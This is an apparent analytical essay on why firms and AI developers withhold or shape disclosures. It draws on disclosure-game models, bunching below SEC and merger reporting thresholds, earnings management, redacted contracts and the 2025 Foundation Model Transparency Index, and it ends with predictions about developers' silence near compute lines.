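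Let x now stand for capability, which investors value, and let the opponent be a regulator that acts if it estimates x at 0.7 or above. Its action lowers the firm's value by 0.5, and publishing is free. In one stable outcome, firms below 0.4 and firms between 0.7 and 0.9 stay silent, while the rest publish. The silent firms average 0.4, so the regulator does not act against them. A firm at 0.8 would be worth only 0.3 if it published and the regulator acted, so it stays silent and is valued at 0.4. A firm at 0.95 would still be worth 0.45 after the regulator acted, so it publishes.

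The firms between 0.7 and 0.9 can hide only because weak firms stay silent too. Similarly, a developer with a strong model can pass for one with nothing worth announcing. If the regulator's action cost 0.55 instead of 0.5, there would also be a stable outcome in which every firm above 0.7 stayed silent and only mid-range firms published.

Full disclosure is always another stable outcome in Wagenhofer's model, but total silence never is. If every firm were silent, investors would value each one at 0.5, so a firm at 0.65 could raise its price by publishing and still stay below the level at which the regulator acts. Unlike the developers in the illustration, a developer whose customers pay for capability therefore has this reason to disclose when it is below the regulator's line.

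Suijs added a fixed cost of publishing, like Verrecchia's, and total silence became possible again. With a publishing cost of 0.1, it can happen if the regulator's line is above 0.5 but no higher than 0.6 and its action costs at least 0.4. Investors' approval is then too small a reward for firms just below the line to publish.

When both regulation and publishing are costly, it can also happen that only the firms just above the line stay silent. Suppose the regulator acts at 0.5, its action costs a firm 0.7 and publishing costs 0.1. In one stable outcome, firms between 0.5 and 0.7 stay silent and all others publish. Firms below 0.5 pay the 0.1 to prove that they should be left alone. Firms above 0.7 can't avoid oversight by staying silent, because the regulator acts on silent firms too, and investors' higher opinion is worth more to them than the 0.1. For the firms in between, that higher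 opinion isn't worth the cost of publishing.

Smith describes a similar pattern in a 1990 model by Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton, in which a firm's good news may attract a new competitor. The firm publishes the news to please investors if the competitor will probably enter the market anyway, but may stay silent if the competitor is undecided. Silence is most useful when it could change what the other side does, which suggests that it would most help AI developers whose position relative to the regulatory line is in real doubt.

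### Two audiences that want opposite news

In the models so far, a firm can prove what it publishes. Newman and Sansing (1993), in *Disclosure Policies with Multiple Users*, and Frank Gigler (1994) studied firms whose statements nobody can check. In Gigler's model, a firm knows how strong demand for its product is. It is about to sell shares, so it wants investors to think demand is high, but it also wants a competitor to think demand is low, so that the competitor will produce less. *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures* (Raghunandan, 2015) sets out the model step by step.

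If the firm spoke privately to each audience, it would always exaggerate demand to investors and play it down to the competitor, so both would ignore what it said. A public statement reaches both. Exaggerating demand then encourages the competitor, and playing it down lowers the share price, so each audience has some reason to believe what the firm says.

The firm still can't credibly give an exact figure. It can only say which of several ranges the truth falls in. Verrecchia gives a simpler case that shows why. A firm knows a value between 0 and 1 and wants its listener's guess to be somewhat higher than the truth. If it wants the guess to be 0.1 too high, it can credibly convey only whether the value is below or above 0.3. The listener then guesses the midpoint of that range, either 0.15 or 0.65. A firm whose value is exactly 0.3 wants a guess of 0.4, which is equally far from both. If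 the firm wants the guess to be at least 0.25 too high, the listener learns nothing.

In Gigler's model, a firm's public statements are informative only when the firm is raising neither too little nor too much money. If one audience matters far more to the firm than the other, the firm goes back to saying whatever it wants that audience to believe.

AI developers have two such audiences, investors and regulators, and they often describe capabilities in broad categories, such as OpenAI's "High". This is only weak support for the model, because companies may have other reasons for using categories, including the difficulty of measuring capabilities exactly.

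Gigler's result also gives reason to distrust private briefings, because telling officials in confidence removes the audience that would have disliked an understatement. Officials have little reason to believe a private assurance that a model isn't dangerous unless they can check it or the law punishes false statements. The American state laws punish some false statements, so developers covered by them are less free to mislead than the firm in Gigler's model.

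Competitors may also distrust bad news. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers two AI laboratories that each have private evidence about coming dangers. A laboratory that warns the other might be exaggerating to slow it down, and disclosing selectively to make a danger look worse can destroy trust in shared evidence. A warning is most credible when the other laboratory is close to being able to verify the danger itself. In the model, laboratories may also set too high a risk threshold for acting because they fear losing their place in the race. Even a developer that wants to publish alarming results may therefore expect to gain little by doing so.

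### Publishing to keep a rule away

Firms may also publish because they expect a law to require it if they don't. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) models two firms that compete for an investor's money. Each chooses how accurate its reports will be before it knows whether the news will be good, much as an AI developer adopts a policy on testing and reporting before it trains a model. A regulator can impose full disclosure, but enforcing the rule costs money.

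Suppose full disclosure would be worth 10 to investors and a rule requiring it would cost 4. The regulator can credibly threaten to impose the rule because doing so would bring a net gain of 6. But if firms voluntarily disclose information worth 6, the rule would add only another 4, which isn't enough to justify its cost. Suijs and Wielhouwer find that firms mostly disclose just enough to reach this point. The cheaper the rule is to enforce, the more firms have to disclose to prevent it, and if the rule is cheap enough, they can't prevent it.

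When enforcement is expensive, both firms can prevent the rule by disclosing equally, but when it is cheaper, one firm must disclose more than the other. The firm that discloses less also escapes the rule, so each would like the other to disclose more, and the attempt may fail. But because unequal disclosure can prevent the rule, officials don't always have to persuade a whole industry. A few leading firms may be enough.

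Companies have sometimes disclosed enough to hold off regulation and sometimes not. In 2007 Harvey Pitt, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned hedge funds that the government would regulate them if they didn't regulate themselves. They didn't disclose enough, and both the United States and the European Union passed laws. Companies improved their reporting of environmental liabilities in the early 1990s when the Commission threatened to act, but not enough to prevent further rules in 1996. Voluntary reporting on social responsibility was still holding off regulation in many places when Suijs and Wielhouwer wrote.

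The AI case so far looks most like environmental liabilities. Leading developers published safety frameworks and made their promises in Seoul, and three American states then passed laws anyway. This fits the model if lawmakers thought the remaining gap was worth the cost of a rule. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that lawmakers largely ignored what companies had already published. Either way, disclosure under threat of regulation is poor evidence that companies would keep publishing if the threat disappeared.

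### Who should go quiet, and about what

Verrecchia warned that results in this field are "highly sensitive to specific modeling assumptions", and models of the same situation sometimes yield opposite results. The predictions below apply where no law requires publication. The predictions about disclosure costs and possible ignorance are the safest, because they follow from simple models with few assumptions. The prediction about developers just above the regulator's line is more speculative.

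1. Developers on both sides of a compute line will keep their training compute quiet, and those with the most to lose to competitors will be the quietest. They all have the figure, so the cause must be the cost of revealing it. Silence about compute is then weak evidence that a model is over the line. Developers should become more open about older models, as the figure becomes less useful to competitors.

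2. Developers with bad results on dangerous-capability tests will stay silent alongside developers that have no results. This should be commonest for new or difficult tests, which outsiders can believe a company hasn't run. It should become rarer once a test is standard and everyone knows that the large companies use it.

3. Where customers and investors reward capability, developers slightly above a line will be quieter than those far above it, who have more to gain from showing what their models can do. If silence turned out to be just as common far above the line, that would count against this prediction.

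4. Developers below a line will publish proof of it mainly where they expect the regulator to act on silence. Where the regulator tolerates silence, those on both sides will say little unless customers reward disclosure.

5. Silence will protect little-known developers above a line better than famous ones, because regulators will assume that most companies like them are below it.

6. When a developer can't prove a result and is speaking to investors and regulators at once, it will give categories or ranges and avoid exact scores. In private it will lean towards whatever its listener wants to hear, unless that listener can check.

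7. Bad news from outsiders, such as an independent test or a serious incident, will lead some developers to release results they already had. The ones that do so will be those whose results are better than people now fear.

8. Voluntary disclosure will increase when a new law looks likely, and will stop at about the point where lawmakers lose interest. A few leading companies will do most of it while others benefit from their efforts. A company that kept publishing well beyond that point, with no threat of a law and no customers to impress, would have motives that these models leave out.

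## Companies and mergers that stay just below a reporting line

Laws that impose duties on AI developers based on training compute are too new to provide evidence of how developers behave near a threshold. American accounting rules have had thresholds based on company size for decades, and thousands of companies publish the relevant figure in every annual report. Researchers can therefore check whether companies deliberately stay below a threshold and what they give up to do so.

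### The $75 million line

After a series of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404 requires the managers of a public company to assess its internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud in its accounts. An outside auditor must then check the assessment. Much of this work costs about the same whatever the size of the company. According to an industry estimate quoted by Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2007) in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, the work cost about 0.5% of revenue at an average multibillion-dollar company but could approach 3% at a small one.

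The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, repeatedly postponed the requirement for companies with a public float below $75 million. Public float is the market value of a company's shares, excluding those held by directors and others who control it. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted these companies from the auditor's check, according to *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog.

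The SEC measured a company's float on only one day a year, the last business day of its second fiscal quarter. A company that was over the line on that day could not easily get back under it. Until December 2005, it first had to keep both its float and its revenue below $25 million for two consecutive years. Small companies therefore had good reason to stay below the line.

Gao and colleagues compared companies below the line with others of similar size that had already crossed it and so had little to gain by shrinking slightly. Their sample covers 6,946 company-years, all with a total market value of $150 million or less. For 2003–2005, they calculated the difference between the two groups' chances of being under $75 million a year later, then subtracted the difference between equivalent groups in 1999–2001, before the line existed. By this measure, the new rules raised exempt companies'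 chances by 8.5 percentage points.

Compared with smaller exempt companies, those closest to the line, with floats of $45 million or more, reduced their investment by 3.3% of total assets, were more likely to pay cash out to shareholders, and saw the number of shares held by outsiders fall by about 4%. All three changes keep a float down. Gao and colleagues also expected these companies to issue new shares less often, but found no clear effect once they controlled for other differences.

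Some companies also seem to have timed their news for the measuring day. Gao and colleagues sorted the press releases from 200 company-quarters into good, bad and neutral news. In the measuring quarter, the share of bad news rose by 29 percentage points among exempt companies relative to the comparison group, a large increase given the average share of 22%. Exempt companies were also 5.4 percentage points less likely to report higher profits that quarter, and their profits rebounded more than usual in the next one. The exact sizes are uncertain because the sample of press releases is small and the profit result is only marginally significant. But the rebound is what one would expect if managers had moved profits into the next quarter.

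Nondorf, Singer and You (2008), in *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance*, also found that market values near the line dipped temporarily in the measuring quarter. They found more avoidance where the chief executive was more powerful. Gao and colleagues found that insiders sold more of their own shares, which pushes the price down, while Nondorf and colleagues found that insiders bought more, which takes shares out of the float. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to the other study including companies that were already over the line.

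Companies had a financial reason to stay below the line. In a draft of a study published in 2010, the economist Peter Iliev found that audit fees doubled and share value fell in the first year for small companies that had to comply. He also suggested that some companies had manipulated their 2004 float to avoid having to comply. McCallen and co-authors, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, estimated that complying companies near the line paid about 50% more in audit fees between 2004 and 2015.

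Managers may have wanted to save their shareholders a wasteful expense or to avoid scrutiny themselves, and Gao and colleagues don't try to separate these motives. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that the exemption saved companies $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014, but that misreported controls cost at least $719 million. If that is right, some managers took steps to avoid a check that was worth more than it cost.

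### Working out a cost from a pile-up

Economists can estimate how much a rule costs from how far companies will go to avoid it. Suppose that without any rule there would be 100 companies in each $5 million band of public float. After a rule takes effect at $75 million, the bands look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Public float | Companies expected without the rule | Companies observed |
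|---|---|---|
| $70–75 million | 100 | 160 |
| $75–80 million | 100 | 40 |
| $80–85 million | 100 | 100 |

There are 60 more companies than expected just below the $75 million line and 60 fewer just above it. At 20 companies per million dollars of float, the missing companies would have had floats between $75 million and $78 million. A company at $76 million shrinks because it has little to give up, while a company at $79 million doesn't because shrinking would cost it more than complying. For a company at $78 million, shrinking by $3 million costs the same as complying. If shrinking would cost that company $1 million in the long run, complying must also cost it about $1 million.

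Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, applied this reasoning to floats from annual reports for 1994 to 2018. They studied the $75 million line and two others, at $25 million and $700 million. Companies below $25 million could disclose less from 1992 to 2008, and newly public companies below $700 million have had several exemptions since 2012. They used the years when a given line was not in force to estimate how many companies to expect in each band. They found clear bunching at all three lines while the rules applied, but none in the other years or at made-up lines, which is strong evidence that the rules caused the bunching.

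Real data are messier than the table. Share prices move, so a company that aims for $74 million can end up at $76 million, and some companies that could easily shrink don't. Ewens and colleagues therefore add up the companies from the smallest float to the largest, with and without the rule. They use the whole area between the two curves, rather than the count in a single band, to find the company that is indifferent.

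The 2022 draft by Ewens and colleagues puts the combined cost of the rules at 4.1% of the median company's market value. The version published in 2024 gives a separate cost for each of the three rules, starting at 1.2%. The draft also estimates that removing these costs would have raised a venture-backed company's yearly chance of going public after 2000 from 0.95% to 1.4%. That increase accounts for only 7.4% of the decline since the years before 2000.

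*Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation* (Dharmapala, 2016) suggests a smaller burden. Dharmapala collected about 161,000 public floats and compared the number just below $75 million with a smooth curve fitted to the rest. He found modest bunching below the line, nearly all of it before 2010.

He also warned that researchers can't work out what a rule costs from bunching alone, because nobody observes what companies pay to keep their float down. In the example above, if shrinking by $3 million cost the indifferent company $3 million instead of $1 million, the same 60 companies would imply that the rule costs three times as much. In place of that unobserved cost, Ewens and colleagues use earlier estimates of what it costs a company to carry the wrong amount of debt. They got similar results with alternatives, but the evidence that companies avoid the lines is still much stronger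 than the evidence for what the rules cost.

The bunching faded just as the exemption became permanent, which is odd because permanence should have made the exemption more valuable. One possible reason is that total compliance costs fell after the first few years, as Ewens and colleagues estimate, though McCallen and co-authors found no early drop. Another is that from December 2005 a company over the line could leave the stricter category as soon as its float fell below $50 million, which made crossing by accident less harmful.

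The studies also disagree about whether companies' operations shrank. Gao and colleagues found less investment, but Ewens and colleagues found that companies mainly replaced shares with debt, without changing their operations. For example, a company can borrow $3 million to buy back shares, which lowers its float without affecting its factories. Gao and colleagues looked at one line in the first years after the act, so both findings could be correct. The debt explanation is easier to believe for the typical company, because borrowing a little more usually costs less than giving up a profitable project.

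### Shrinking to keep accounts private

The companies near $75 million were mostly avoiding an audit bill. Many private companies in Europe have to publish an income statement if they grow past a size threshold, and competitors, customers and suppliers can then see their sales and profit.

Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya (2018), in *Size management by European private firms to minimize proprietary costs of disclosure*, estimated that at least 8% of companies near a reporting line keep their size down to stay below it. The average company that does so gives up more than 6% of its assets. Several factors that make disclosure more useful to competitors predict which companies do this, which suggests that their motive is to keep information from competitors.

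For a company with €10 million in assets, a 6% reduction is €600,000, but the reduction could cost the company much less than that. If the company decides against a new machine, it keeps the money it would have spent and loses only what the machine would have earned beyond the cost of paying for it. If it uses spare cash to pay off a loan, its assets fall and it may lose almost nothing.

These companies can change their size so that the duty never applies, an option Verrecchia's model leaves out. A regulator that sees no income statement can't tell whether a company is naturally small or has deliberately stayed small.

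### Mergers the authorities don't hear about

Before 1976, American companies that wanted to buy a competitor often did so quietly, hoping the two businesses would be too entangled to separate by the time the authorities found out. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act ended this for large deals by requiring companies to notify the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission before they merge. A small deal can still be illegal if it harms competition, but the authorities have to discover it themselves.

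*The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* explains that amendments effective in 2001 raised the minimum deal size for notification from $15 million to $50 million, to be adjusted over time. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) used the change to study what companies do when they no longer have to report a whole class of deals to the authorities. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Mergers between competitors rose sharply in that group, and Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies' response to the lighter scrutiny.

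After the reporting line rose above these companies, they made deals they would otherwise have avoided, without having to shrink anything or disguise a price. The notification requirement had apparently been deterring mergers that never appeared in the authorities' files, so a count of blocked deals would have understated the rule's effect.

Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that Wollmann hadn't shown any harm to competition. The objection is fair, since two competitors may merge because they can run one warehouse more cheaply than two. Wollmann's later research on dialysis clinics partly answers it. Patients need treatment several times a week and can't travel far, so even a small deal can leave one company owning every clinic in a town. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, exempt dialysis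 mergers almost completely escaped enforcement and made care worse, while the authorities policed reported ones effectively. Requiring notice of every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have cost $10 million and brought benefits of about $2 billion. Dialysis is an unusually local business, however, so requiring notice may be much less worthwhile in other industries.

Other companies do adjust their deals to stay below the reporting line. In a 2023 paper, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart report about 40% more deals just below the line than one would expect. They summarise the research in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). These deals tend to have contract terms that leave more room to assign a low value. For example, a buyer might agree to pay part of the price later if the business does well, then argue that this promise isn't worth much today,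 so that the deal falls below the line and doesn't have to be reported.

A merger's price is harder to manipulate when the target is publicly traded. In *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, Aggarwal and Baxamusa studied unreported mergers with publicly traded targets. They found that the merged companies and their competitors spent less on research than after reported mergers, while industries became more concentrated. This comparison is weaker evidence than Wollmann's because unreported deals differ from reported ones in size and probably in other ways. But it suggests that unreported mergers can matter even when nobody has manipulated the price.

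A reporting line can also miss important deals because it measures the wrong thing. Kepler, McClure and Stewart (2024) point out in *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital* that some merger rules use the book value of the target's assets, which under accounting standards excludes most intangible capital. A drug company's research may be nearly all of its worth but barely appear in its accounts. They find that thousands of acquisitions went unreported for this reason, and that the buyers could then charge higher markups. Compute lines in AI law have a similar weakness.

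In May 2026 the SEC proposed raising the line for its strictest category of company from $700 million of public float to $2 billion. The change would exempt companies below that line from an auditor's check of their internal controls (Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies*, 2026). About 81% of reporting companies would qualify for lighter disclosure (CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Discusses SEC’s Proposed Filer Status Framework and Expanded Disclosure Relief*, 2026). The law professor George Georgiev (2026) urged the SEC not to adopt the proposal in its current form, because it would make lighter disclosure "the permanent default rather than an on-ramp".

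The SEC would average a company's share price over ten trading days, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations*. Bad news timed for a single day would then have less effect, making the new line harder to dodge in that respect. But a company would enter the strict category only after two consecutive years above the line, so a well-timed dip every second year might be enough to stay out.

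### Looking poor for a trade regulator

Companies also adjust their figures when a regulator is deciding how to treat them and no fixed line is involved. American producers can apply for protection from imports, and the US International Trade Commission then investigates whether imports have injured them, so low profits help their case.

Jones (1991), in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, looked at these companies' accruals, the accounting entries that record income or costs before or after the cash changes hands. Managers have some freedom over accruals and can, for example, write off a customer's unpaid bill this year or wait until next year. Jones estimated each company's normal accruals from changes in its sales and the amount of equipment it owned, and treated the rest as the managers' choice. In the year the commission completed its investigation, that remainder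 lowered reported income.

Companies that ask for protection are often in real financial trouble, and a statistical model could mistake some of that trouble for manipulation. In *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe*, Godsell, Welker and Zhang (2017) also found that companies lowered their reported income around the start of an investigation, and the effect was stronger where accounting figures directly determined the size of the tariff. That pattern makes real trouble a less likely explanation, because trouble wouldn't obviously vary with how the tariff was set.

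The effect was weaker when more companies had joined the complaint. A tariff protects every producer, so a company with many partners bears all the harm of looking unprofitable but gets only a share of the extra protection. In an AI industry with a few large developers, by contrast, if one of them could prevent a rule by making its models look less capable, it would get much of the benefit itself.

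Godsell and colleagues also found that companies lowered their income less when they were raising money. In an interview with the Smith School of Business, *Telling a Tale for a Tariff*, Welker described preliminary evidence that private companies lowered their income more than public ones, which have to think of their share price. This fits the idea that having investors watching limits how far a company will understate its performance to officials. An AI developer about to sell shares should therefore be less tempted to understate its models' capabilities than one with plenty of cash.

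Managers in both studies could have produced these results without inventing figures, by consistently skewing the judgements that accounting rules allow in one direction. AI developers have similar discretion in how they elicit a model's capabilities.

### Real shrinking and relabelling

A regulator should care whether a company below the line has changed its activities or only its paperwork. If the line exists because large AI training runs are risky, a developer that stays under it by training a weaker model has reduced the risk, though its customers may be worse off. A developer that gets the same capability in a way the law doesn't count leaves the risk in place, and the regulator knows less about it.

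The accounting cases include real changes, such as cutting investment, and changes in reporting alone, such as moving bad news forward by a few weeks. Replacing shares with debt changes the company's finances but not what it makes. One way to tell real changes from reporting changes is to look at what happens afterwards, as Gao and colleagues did when they checked whether profits rebounded. Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek (2025) develop this into a general method in *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management*, using the fact that the two kinds of change show up in different parts of later earnings when they reverse.

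For AI, the nearest equivalent would be to compare capability with compute. A developer that had truly held back should have a model weaker than its competitors' larger ones. If a model just under a compute line performs as well as models far above it, the developer may have distilled it from a larger model or may have better methods. A regulator can't tell which from the comparison alone, but can use it to decide which developers to question.

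### Why bunching will be hard to see in AI

Bunching studies need many companies near the line. Suppose ten AI models land close to a compute line, and each would be equally likely to fall on either side if no developer were avoiding it. Eight or more would still fall below it by chance about one time in 18. Ten models therefore provide little evidence about avoidance unless nearly all of them are on the same side.

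The number of models needed to detect avoidance depends on how common it is. If 8% of the developers that would have landed just above the line moved just below it, 54% of nearby models would be below instead of 50%. Researchers would need about 1,200 models near the line to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that difference from chance. If half of those developers moved, about 30 models would be enough. AI researchers could therefore detect widespread avoidance within a few years, but avoidance at the rate Bernard and colleagues estimate for European companies would probably go undetected.

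They would also need to see the figure the line applies to. Every listed American company has to state its public float, whichever side of the line it is on. Developers below a compute line usually don't have to publish their compute, so the data would be missing just below the line, where the pile-up should be. Outsiders can estimate it, but if their estimates are often wrong by a factor of two, a tight cluster will appear spread across both sides of the line.

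Ewens and colleagues could use years without a rule as a comparison because the spread of company sizes doesn't change much on its own. But AI training runs have grown so quickly that those of 2023 are a poor guide to how large those of 2026 would have been without a law.

In other respects, AI developers can avoid a compute line more easily than the companies in these studies could avoid theirs. A company can't fully control its share price, but a developer decides how many operations to run and can stop just short of the limit. If developers do avoid compute lines, their true compute figures should cluster more tightly below the line than public floats do, even if outsiders can't see it. Revenue lines are harder to avoid, because a developer whose sales double every year would have to turn away many customers to stay below $500 million for long.

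The incentive may also differ in size. Complying with Section 404 was expensive for a company worth $75 million, but the paperwork for a frontier model costs little compared with the training run. A developer would therefore shrink a large run mainly if it feared competitors or closer supervision.

Because there are so few developers, officials may learn more from one company's records than from any statistical test. An email in which a developer explains why it cut a planned training run to just below the reporting line would be much better evidence of avoidance than ten models that fall just below it.

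## Redacted contracts and merged business segments: hiding facts from competitors

A company that withholds a figure usually says that competitors could use it. A company hiding bad results can give the same reason, and outsiders can't check it without the figure. Accounting researchers have tried to separate the two motives by studying which companies withhold information, what they leave out and whether investors penalize them for it. Occasionally a new rule forces companies to disclose what they had withheld, and researchers can then examine it directly.

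### Blacked-out contracts

Listed American companies must file their important contracts with the SEC, and competitors can read them. A company may black out a detail, such as a price, if it isn't material to investors and publishing it would cause competitive harm. Readers can see the black mark, so they know the company has the information and chose to withhold it.

In *Redacted Disclosure*, Verrecchia and Weber (2006) studied which companies redact contracts and what happens to their shares. Companies in competitive industries were more likely to redact, which is consistent with wanting to keep facts from competitors. Companies issuing long-term debt were less likely to redact, perhaps because lenders dislike missing terms.

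Redaction also seems to make a company's shares more expensive to trade. A share dealer might buy at $9.95 and sell at $10.05, and part of that 10-cent gap protects the dealer against traders who know more about the company. Verrecchia and Weber found that this part was larger when companies redacted, and that fewer shares changed hands. Investors generally pay less for such shares, so redaction can make it harder to raise money.

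Loss-making companies also redacted more, which could fit either motive. A weak company may fear that a competitor will undercut it, or it may be hiding how weak it is. The wider gap doesn't show which motive is at work, because investors are wary of missing information whatever the reason.

*Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* (Bao, Kim and Su, 2022) uses short selling to distinguish companies' motives for redacting contracts. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so unusually heavy short selling suggests that some investors expect bad news. According to the researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, companies that asked to redact at such times later had worse profits and share returns, while those that asked when short selling was unusually light later had better results. Companies that attract short sellers may do badly anyway, but the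 contrast suggests that some redactions protect valuable secrets and others hide bad news.

In 2019 the SEC began supervising redactions less closely. Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022) found in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* that companies then redacted more often and insider trading became more pronounced. The increase in insider trading suggests that some of the redacted facts mattered to investors, since insiders can't profit from facts that don't. The extra redactions alone could just mean that redacting had become easier.

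### When secrets become more valuable

Competitive industries differ from others in many ways, so a better test would change the value of secrecy and little else. Glaeser (2018), in *The effects of proprietary information on corporate disclosure and transparency*, came close by using the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which American states adopted in different years. Glaeser also measured companies' reliance on secrecy from their annual reports and from later lawsuits. Companies that came to rely more on trade secrets published less proprietary information and more information of other kinds.

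States may have changed other business laws at the same time, but it is hard to see why those changes would push the two kinds of disclosure in opposite directions. The finding is also a reason not to judge AI developers by the length of their system cards, since a developer could publish more pages each year while revealing less about how it built the model.

*Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure* (Li, Lin and Zhang, 2018) studied a legal doctrine that helps a company stop a departing employee from joining a competitor if the new job would inevitably reveal the company's secrets. Where state courts adopted it, competitors found it harder to learn secrets by hiring people, so published facts became more useful to them. Companies responded by naming fewer of their customers, especially where new competitors threatened to enter the market. The response was weaker among companies that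 relied more on outside finance.

A competitor that learns a customer's name can call the customer and offer a lower price, so this study is better evidence of competitive secrecy than a general count of how much companies disclose.

### Merged business lines

Large companies have to report results for each main line of business, or segment. Suppose a company makes a profit of $30 million on $100 million of lock sales and $10 million on $300 million of door sales. If it reports them as one segment, readers see only a 10% profit margin. That figure hides the high margin on locks (30%) from competitors and the low margin on doors (about 3%) from shareholders.

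Until the late 1990s, American companies had a lot of freedom to combine business segments in their reports. An accounting standard called SFAS 131 then required them to report the segments their managers used internally, and to restate the previous year's results in the same way. Berger and Hann (2003), in *The impact of SFAS no. 131 on information and monitoring*, compared the two versions of that year's results. Companies reported more segments under the new standard, which revealed business lines that the old reports had hidden.

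*The Impact of the Management Approach on Segment Reporting* explains that researchers disagreed about why companies had hidden these segments. Botosan and Stanford (2005) found that the newly visible segments were in less competitive industries, which suggests that companies wanted to avoid attracting new competitors. Berger and Hann (2007) found that the hidden segments were performing badly, which suggests that managers wanted to avoid awkward questions from shareholders. But a segment's profit depends partly on how a company divides shared costs such as its head office, so some of these segments may have looked weaker than they were.

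Bens, Berger and Monahan (2011) used confidential Census Bureau plant records to group each company's plants by industry, then checked whether each group appeared as a separate segment in the company's published accounts. Companies were more likely to merge a group into another segment when separate reporting would have helped competitors or exposed managers to more pressure from shareholders. Among companies that reported only one segment, the researchers found no sign of the shareholder motive. Some companies may also have merged plants because they ran them as one business.

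Verrecchia and Weber found that companies redacted more in competitive industries, while Botosan and Stanford found that companies hid business segments in uncompetitive ones. These findings can both be right, because an existing competitor may want to know contract prices, while a newcomer wants to know which markets are profitable. Asking who could act on a particular fact is therefore more useful than asking whether the industry is competitive.

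### What AI developers leave out

The broadest measure of what AI developers leave undisclosed is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items about their main models. The items cover the resources used to build the model, the model itself, and its use after release. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six reports from public sources. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then correct their scores or disclose more.

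The average score was 41 out of 100. The table also shows how many items each company disclosed on risks and on compute, which includes energy and water use.

| Company | Total score | Compute items (of 9) | Risk items (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 9 | 5 |
| Writer | 72 | 9 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 2 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 0 | 3 |
| Google | 41 | 1 | 1 |
| Amazon | 39 | 1 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 0 | 3 |
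| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 1 |
| Meta | 31 | 2 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0 |

The average had been 58 in 2024, but comparing the two averages exaggerates the decline. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same, the researchers made several of the others stricter, and the set of companies changed. The nine companies in both editions fell by about 5 or 6 points on average. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM rose from 64 to 95.

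According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, so a low score may partly reflect lack of effort.

Some companies became more secretive about specific facts. AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming its compute provider.

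Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, meeting 15% of the items on average. The averages were 25% for how people use the models, 26% for compute, 29% for impact, 32% for risks and 40% for capabilities. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results at release, but only four published risk results. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how many of the answers a model had already seen.

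*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied the same 24 disclosure items to 41 releases of models that anyone can download, so the items did not change between comparisons. Between one release and the next, disclosure fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed level in seven. Only two of the 41 releases met the item on training compute.

That last result is weaker evidence of secrecy than it looks. Training usually takes about six operations per weight for each token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. Anyone can count the weights in a downloadable model, and 37 of the 41 releases gave the amount of training data, so withholding the exact compute figure hides little. Some releases gave partial figures, such as hours of chip use, but without enough detail to satisfy the item.

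### Competitors, courts or regulators?

The leading developers seem to withhold compute information mostly to keep it from competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed none of the compute items but three of the five risk items. If they were mainly worried about regulators, they would have more reason to hide their risk results than their compute, because regulators already assume that both companies train very large models.

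AI21 Labs provides a little more evidence. In 2024 it published a figure of 6 × 10^23 operations, about a seventeenth of the European threshold. Its 2025 model may have used more, but such a small developer is unlikely to have stopped publishing out of fear of the threshold.

IBM and Writer, the two companies that disclosed all the compute items, may also have risked less by doing so. IBM put the cost of its model at $10 million and Writer at $7–8 million, so a competitor training much larger models would learn little from their disclosures. Both sell to businesses, which have their own reasons to ask how a supplier built its model. Companies that sell mainly to businesses disclosed about five times as many items on the resources used to build their models as the rest did.

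Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) attributes differences like these mainly to companies' own priorities, because industry-wide incentives can't explain such a wide range of scores. But these 13 companies have different customers, competitors and legal problems, so IBM and OpenAI could care equally about transparency and still disclose very different amounts.

Companies often give competition as their reason for withholding information. Anthropic did so for 27 of the 100 items, and Google said its compute figures could help competitors work out its methods. In the redaction studies, some companies that cited competitive harm turned out to be hiding bad news, which is a reason to treat such claims with caution.

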